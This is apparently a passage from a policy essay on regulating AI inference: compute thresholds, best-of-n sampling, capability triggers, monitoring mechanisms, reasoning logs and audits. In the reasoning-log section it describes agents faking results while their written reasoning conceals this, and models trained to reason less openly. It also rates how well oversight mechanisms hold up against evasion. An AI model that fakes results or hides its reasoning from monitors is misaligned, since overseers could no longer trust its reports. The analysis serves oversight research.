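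The guidelines seem to treat distillation differently depending on who does it. The developer in the earlier example crossed the EU threshold by using 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate answers and 6 × 10²³ to train its 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP model on the best ones. If another company did the same work, the guidelines would apparently count only the compute that directly updates the weights, because the original model isn't in the systemic-risk class. That is about 7% of the original training compute, well below the one-third threshold. Counting the compute used to generate the answers would raise the share to 42%.

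A company that passes the test has to document only its own modification, unless the original model posed systemic risk. In that case, the company takes on the systemic-risk duties for the modified model and must notify the Commission. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's own service, the Commission decides case by case who made the modification, and control of the weights may be an important factor.

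The state laws cover only model developers, and New York's definition of a developer excludes companies that only use, host, license or build on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The EU has separate rules for finished AI products. If the painkiller service counted as a medical device, the rules for high-risk AI could apply to it from August 2, 2028. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the rules cover a high-risk system in service before its deadline only if its design changes significantly after that date. Cutting the number of answers from sixteen to two might count as such a change, since it removes most of the warnings, but it could also be considered routine tuning.

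Under the Code, a material change in how customers use a model, or in the products they build it into, can also be a reason for the original developer to update the Model Report. If many customers started running a model as a hacking agent with a thousand attempts per target, the developer might have to reassess the model even if it had changed nothing itself. A developer that hosts the model can see some of this use in its logs.

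With open weights, the developer has no such logs. The Code suggests monitoring software repositories and public forums instead. It also requires safety measures that suit how the developer releases the model and that resist attempts to remove them by fine-tuning. Someone who downloads the model can still change any setting on their own machines, and this triggers no update duty for them under the rules described here. Ansari treats such local use as a gap in coverage, because controls that depend on a cloud provider don't work there.

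The New York governor's signing memo for the RAISE Act, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), allows a developer to describe the limits of what it knows when it reports an incident with a model that an unaffiliated third party modified. The developer of an open-weight model may not know which system prompt, scorer or number of sampled answers led to the harm.

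## Rules aimed at the running system

A company that runs best-of-16 on someone else's model uses no training compute, so most of the duties described so far don't apply to it. One way to cover such companies is to keep the compute threshold but count inference compute towards it.

### Counting inference towards the threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, propose converting a model's extra inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute. The baseline is the inference compute of a model whose developer balanced its size against its training data most efficiently. Inference compute two to three orders of magnitude above the baseline counts as about two extra orders of magnitude of training compute. Performance usually levels off after that, except in mathematics and coding, where five to six orders count as three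 to four.

In their example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP has a baseline of 10¹¹ FLOP per request, but its developer uses 10¹⁵. They count this as three extra orders of magnitude, equivalent to two orders of magnitude more training compute, which raises the total to 10²⁶ FLOP and puts the model above the EU threshold. The increase is actually four orders of magnitude, but the error matters little because the benefit levels off at about two orders of magnitude of training compute.

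A bigger problem is that Pistillo and Villalobos define inference compute per request, but 10¹¹ FLOP is roughly what such a model needs for one token. If it was trained on the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the model has about 91 billion parameters and uses 1.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. A 500-token answer takes about 9 × 10¹³ FLOP.

| Baseline | Extra inference at 10¹⁵ FLOP per request | Training equivalent | Above the EU threshold? |
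|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 4 orders | 10²⁶ | Yes |
| One 500-token answer | 1 order | 5 × 10²⁴ to 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Only at the top of the range |

If the baseline is one token, an ordinary 500-token answer is 2.7 orders of magnitude above it, and any model trained with more than about 10²³ FLOP would cross the EU threshold with an answer of a few paragraphs. If the baseline is one answer, the developer in the example generates about eleven answers per request and may stay exempt. A law would have to define the length of a normal answer, which is difficult because reasoning models' answers have no obvious normal length.

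Pistillo and Villalobos raise two doubts of their own. Evading the threshold this way makes every request more expensive, so few developers may do it. And because inference compute can replace so much training compute in mathematics and coding, regulators might have to monitor models trained with as little as 10²² FLOP, and there are far too many of those to monitor.

As a simpler fix, they propose that the law either cover every model distilled from a teacher above the threshold or apply a threshold ten times lower to distilled models. The first option would catch a company that trains a huge teacher, never releases it and sells only the student. At the end of 2024, fewer than 40 organisations had a model above 10²⁴ FLOP, so even a tenth of the EU's threshold would have been manageable then. The number is surely higher now.

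Ord's more basic objection is that counting inference would turn a threshold for dangerous models into one for dangerous uses, which differ between customers and can change by the hour. Ord suggests keeping the training threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP for models in general and adding a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from large inference budgets. The developer would know before release which threshold applied.

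Ord concedes that this makes the rule more complex and its boundaries less clear. Training for long reasoning is now routine, so the lower threshold would apply to most new models, including Qwen3-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop.

### Where one run ends

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) gives further reasons not to regulate AI agents by their inference compute. The benefit of extra inference depends on the method, the task and the model, so no single figure for that benefit will always be right. Several companies can run the same agent on the same problem without knowing about one another, and each run makes it more likely that one of them finds a dangerous solution. An agent can also train itself on the results of its own searches and then need much less inference to do the same thing.

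It is also unclear what counts as one run, because an agent can store its results and reuse them. Suppose a law limited each request to 10¹⁵ FLOP. A company that wanted to use 10¹⁷ FLOP could send 100 requests, starting each new one from the best result saved so far.

Osogami would limit the number of actions an agent takes before a human steps in. A company would give the regulator a list of permitted actions, the proposed limit and evidence that shorter sequences of actions are safe. If experience showed that sequences of up to 99 actions carried very low risk, the agent could take 100. Only actions with outside effects, such as calls to other software, would need to count toward the limit.

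Companies could easily log actions, and a limit on them suits long agent runs. OpenAI's agents took more than 17,000 automated actions in the Hugging Face break-in, so even a generous limit would probably have interrupted them. However, the safety evidence can cover only a tiny sample of possible action sequences, since ten permitted actions can form 10²⁰ different sequences of twenty. Osogami also has no solution for agents that happen to cooperate without a common controller. A limit on actions wouldn't restrict sampling either, because the painkiller service sends a user one answer whether it draws two candidates or sixteen.

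### Measured capability, size or spending

A law could instead apply to models that can do certain things, however much compute went into them. An early draft of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, came close to this. It covered models trained with enough compute that they would be expected to match a 10²⁶ FLOP model from 2024 on common benchmarks. Such a rule would keep pace with better algorithms without amendment.

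Capability thresholds are hard to write into law because test scores depend on the inference budget. Suppose a law covered any model that can reliably complete hacking tasks that take a person eight hours. In AISI's tests, the strongest models fell well short of that threshold with a small token budget and passed it with a large one, so the same model would be exempt or covered depending on the budget the tester chose. Setting one generous budget in law would work only for a while, because longer tasks need more tokens and, as AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out, a fixed budget eventually runs out. The law would have to tie the budget to the length of the task.

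A capability trigger also comes late, because the developer has to train the model before anyone can test it. Companies that want to slow AI development have therefore looked for earlier measures. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Companies would cross each limit only once they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

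Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code or solve science problems. Two models with the same loss can therefore have very different abilities, which is a good reason to also track what the finished model can do. Loss also doesn't reflect how much inference a company uses. It comes from scoring a fixed text, so it stays the same whether the company draws one answer per question or a thousand.

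Some proposals would go further and let regulators decide case by case whether a company may advance. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers this ideal if a government does it well. But risk assessment is subjective, which makes the approach more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government than a fixed rule.

Revenue is much easier to verify. A revenue test on its own would cover everything a large company runs, including how many answers it samples and which filters it uses. SB 53 already has a revenue test, but only in addition to its 10²⁶ threshold. A revenue test alone would miss small companies, which can do serious damage with a downloaded model because, as AISI's network tests suggest, an AI-run attack can be very cheap.

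SB 1047 also had a spending test: its final version covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. At the chip price used earlier, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million, so a 30% fall in price would have exempted an identical training run. Spending on inference would be an even worse trigger because, like total inference compute, it mostly reflects a model's popularity.

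### Disclosing and checking the settings

Whichever trigger a law uses, the regulator has to find out about changes to a live system. A rule could require each company to record the settings its safety claims depend on. For the painkiller service, these would be the number of answers, the versions of the model, scorer and filters, and what happens when no answer passes. The company would test the service at the lowest and highest settings it planned to use, file the results, and give notice before going outside that range. To cut the number of answers from sixteen to two, it would have to either test the service at two or give notice first.

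Testing at several budgets needn't cost much more than testing at one, because if testers record when the agent solves each task, one long run also shows what it would have achieved with a smaller budget. At AISI's average of about $10 for a full-budget hacking run, running 71 tasks five times each would cost about $3,600. A small firm would have more trouble finding people who can build good tests than paying for the runs. It could reasonably rely on the developer's tests as long as it used the model within the range they covered.

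Publishing every setting would help attackers, who could look for the easiest way past a filter. Companies could file sensitive details with the regulator and publish the rest.

A regulator also has to check that the company actually uses the settings it filed. This is easy for common failures. An auditor who asks the painkiller service 50 questions should see one or two answers without the warning if the service uses best-of-16, about 20 if it uses best-of-4 and 32 if it uses best-of-2. The auditor has to use ordinary accounts, because the company could give known auditors better service.

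Audits of live systems work best for frequent failures. For rare ones, records of settings work better because an audit would need many requests. In the earlier weapons example, cutting *n* from 16 to 8 raised the chance of a dangerous answer to 1 in 256. An auditor would need about 770 disguised requests for a 95% chance of seeing even one dangerous answer, while a trustworthy record of *n* would show the change immediately.

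### Twenty mechanisms, and whom they work against

Much of the technology needed for such records already exists. Ansari sorted twenty possible mechanisms for governing inference into three groups (monitoring, verification and enforcement) and rated how ready each mechanism is. The ratings are based mainly on academic papers and on May 2026 documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

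| Rating | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Token counts per request; separate counts of reasoning and cached tokens; region that served a request; customer identity and request tracing | Signed tool calls; evaluation reports; records of retrieved documents and citations; visible reasoning | Access control; output filters; regional limits; rate limits; permissions for agents' actions; isolation of tools; suspension of access |
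| Two to three years away | Logs of which experts a model activates | Proof that a model ran on secure hardware | |
| Five to ten years away | | Mathematical proof that a given model produced an answer; hardware certificate for each answer | |
| Speculative | Energy use per request | | |

Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms are in the top row, "deployable", but that means only that some commercial provider uses the underlying technology, not that a regulator could rely on it. Evaluation reports qualify although no provider signs its results cryptographically. When evidence conflicted, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. A second person re-rated seven mechanisms, agreed on five, and was one step more cautious on the other two. The agreement score was 0.74, or 0.53 by a stricter formula, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Seven is a small sample, so the ratings are best read as informed judgements.

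Even simple token counts would help a regulator check the value of *n* that a company has filed. If the company draws sixteen 500-token answers to each question, the model's provider bills it for 8,000 output tokens per question, compared with 1,000 at best-of-2. The bills wouldn't show whether the company had switched to a worse scorer.

Ansari then asked how well each mechanism works against different adversaries. A user tries to misuse a service, while a deployer, the organisation running the model, may lie about what it is running. These are the numbers of mechanisms rated adequate, out of twenty:

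| Adversary's resources | User | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| High (a state, for example) | 3 | 0 |

Ansari rates no mechanism as adequate against a state-level deployer, which can run the model on its own hardware and ignore the providers' logs, filters and limits. Seventeen are rated inadequate, while secure hardware, signed tool calls and rate limits are rated as partial protection. The rating for rate limits seems generous, because Ansari reasons that the deployer must still use a commercial platform to operate at a large scale, and a state with enough data centres wouldn't have to.

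The medium-resource deployer matters more for a domestic law, because it could be an ordinary company willing to deceive its regulator. Only secure hardware and signed tool calls are adequate against such a deployer, and none of the four providers yet offers secure hardware as part of its normal model service. Most of the fifteen "deployable" mechanisms would therefore help against careless companies and ordinary misuse, but a regulator would need unannounced tests or stronger proof to deal with a dishonest company.

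Providers also implement output filtering differently. Amazon sells a configurable filter, Anthropic runs its own, OpenAI offers a free checker that customers have to call themselves, and Google lets customers set thresholds for four kinds of harm. A law that required only "output filtering" would mean something different on each platform. Google also adds its own check for child abuse images to the Anthropic models it hosts. As a result, only the company that runs the final product can describe the whole configuration.

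Most of these rules don't reach open-weight models, and for models that people run on their own computers, Ansari relies on controlling the chips instead. Filters that a provider runs separately still work after fine-tuning because they aren't part of the weights, but whoever controls the computer can leave them out. The developer of an open-weight model can't hold anything back after release, so it is especially important to test such models beforehand with large compute budgets and with their safeguards removed.

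### Privacy and logs of reasoning

Records of conversations contain what users wrote, unlike records of settings and token counts. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to surveillance of communications, and it is unclear whether European or American privacy law would allow as much monitoring as enforcement might need. Under current practice, most conversations would also be gone by the time of an annual audit. OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days and Google for up to 90, and OpenAI has agreed to keep nothing for some customers. A company could, however, keep records of its settings for years with little risk to users' privacy.

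Reasoning logs are the most intrusive kind of record, and potentially the most informative. An agent's final report might look fine while its reasoning shows that it planned to fake a result. Requiring these logs would help investigators, but providers differ in how much of the reasoning they make available. According to Ansari, Anthropic can return the model's reasoning in full, as a summary or not at all. OpenAI returns only summaries, and Google shows the reasoning in its own console but gives customers' software only a signed code that stands for it.

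The written reasoning may also leave out what caused the answer. Suppose an agent fakes results in 1% of its runs, and its reasoning reveals this in 60% of those. A clean log, meaning one with no sign of faking, then lowers the estimated chance that the results were faked from 1% to about 0.4%. That is useful, but in 10,000 runs about 40 fakes would still have clean logs. A log that shows faking is therefore much stronger evidence than a clean one. Ansari rates visible reasoning as adequate only against users with low or medium resources, because a deployer can switch it off and someone who fine-tunes the model can train it to reason less openly.

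If regulators fined companies for what the reasoning logs contained, the logs could become less reliable. Companies would have a motive to train models to write more innocent-looking reasoning, whether or not the models' behaviour improved. It would be safer to penalise the behaviour and use the logs only to investigate it.

### California's recommendations

Under SB 53, companies mostly design their own safety practices and disclose them so that the government can check them. Singer and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify". California's November 2026 recommendations would replace some of this self-regulation with the state standards and independent testing mentioned earlier. According to the Governor of California, companies would also need verified procedures for shutting models down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive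 self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

Testing during deployment would address the main weakness of pre-release tests if testers examined the settings customers get and tested again when those settings changed. An annual test would have missed Grok's 16-hour fault and probably most of the month-long drop in Claude Code's reasoning effort.

California has begun to organise the people who would do this work. SB 813, a separate law, creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Newsom has ordered state agencies to speed up both.

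The standards would apply regardless of the 10²⁶ threshold, but it is unclear which companies they would cover. The governor's announcement refers to "all AI developers" in one place and "all AI companies" in another. "Developers" might still exclude the second painkiller company, which develops no model of its own, while "companies" would include it, along with thousands of small businesses that have added a chatbot to their websites.

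Full independent testing would be a heavy burden for those businesses. A workable law would probably require little more from them than incident reports and a record of settings, and reserve audits for large services or dangerous uses. Ansari also cites a proposal by O'Keefe and Frazier to let some rules take effect only once AI has automated enough compliance work to make it affordable. This would spare small firms but could delay a safeguard that people need now.

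The recommendations have no legal force until the Legislature acts on them. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

### Audited accounts of compute

The compute disclosures that Dean and Larsen, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, want from AI companies would work in four steps:

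1. The company logs every workload with its GPU-hours and details such as the model, the time and the customer's access key. For customer requests it also logs the number of tokens, and the text itself unless the customer has an agreement that forbids keeping it.
2. It converts different chips to a common unit and sorts the work into categories, including serving customers, safeguards, research that improves capabilities, other research and idle time.
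3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as unrelated to capabilities.
4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

They would first put these reports in companies' SB 53 frameworks, then move them somewhere with stronger penalties for false statements, such as financial disclosures.

The plan is meant to verify that companies have slowed their capabilities research, so the published totals reveal little about deployment configurations. If a service cuts *n* from 16 to 2 while its traffic grows eightfold, its compute for serving customers stays the same. The underlying logs are more useful, because an auditor could divide tokens by requests and see the cut without reading anyone's conversation.

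Dean and Larsen think the basic method would be too easy to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tried hard to mislead the auditor. That is accurate enough to detect a large shift away from capabilities research, but less useful for checking safeguards, which take 4% of compute in their invented example. If the error is 6% of total compute, a company could switch off all its safeguards and stay within the margin of error.

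Companies could also relabel capabilities research as other work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would be simple and hard to evade. But it would leave the company no separate allowance for safety research. Their narrower definition errs towards counting too much, since they consider it worse to miss research that speeds up AI than to include some that doesn't. Companies would be more tempted to relabel their work under a legal cap on capabilities research than if they only had to publish the figures.

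Anthropic has started to publish such figures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

Trade secrets limit how much of this the public will see. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it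 could and couldn't discuss.

Audits of live systems could follow the same pattern. The auditor would see every setting, and the public would see the verdict and a list of what the company withheld. The public would still have to trust the auditor, so it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. A setting like the number of answers drawn should be much easier to publish than research methods, since it would help a competitor very little.
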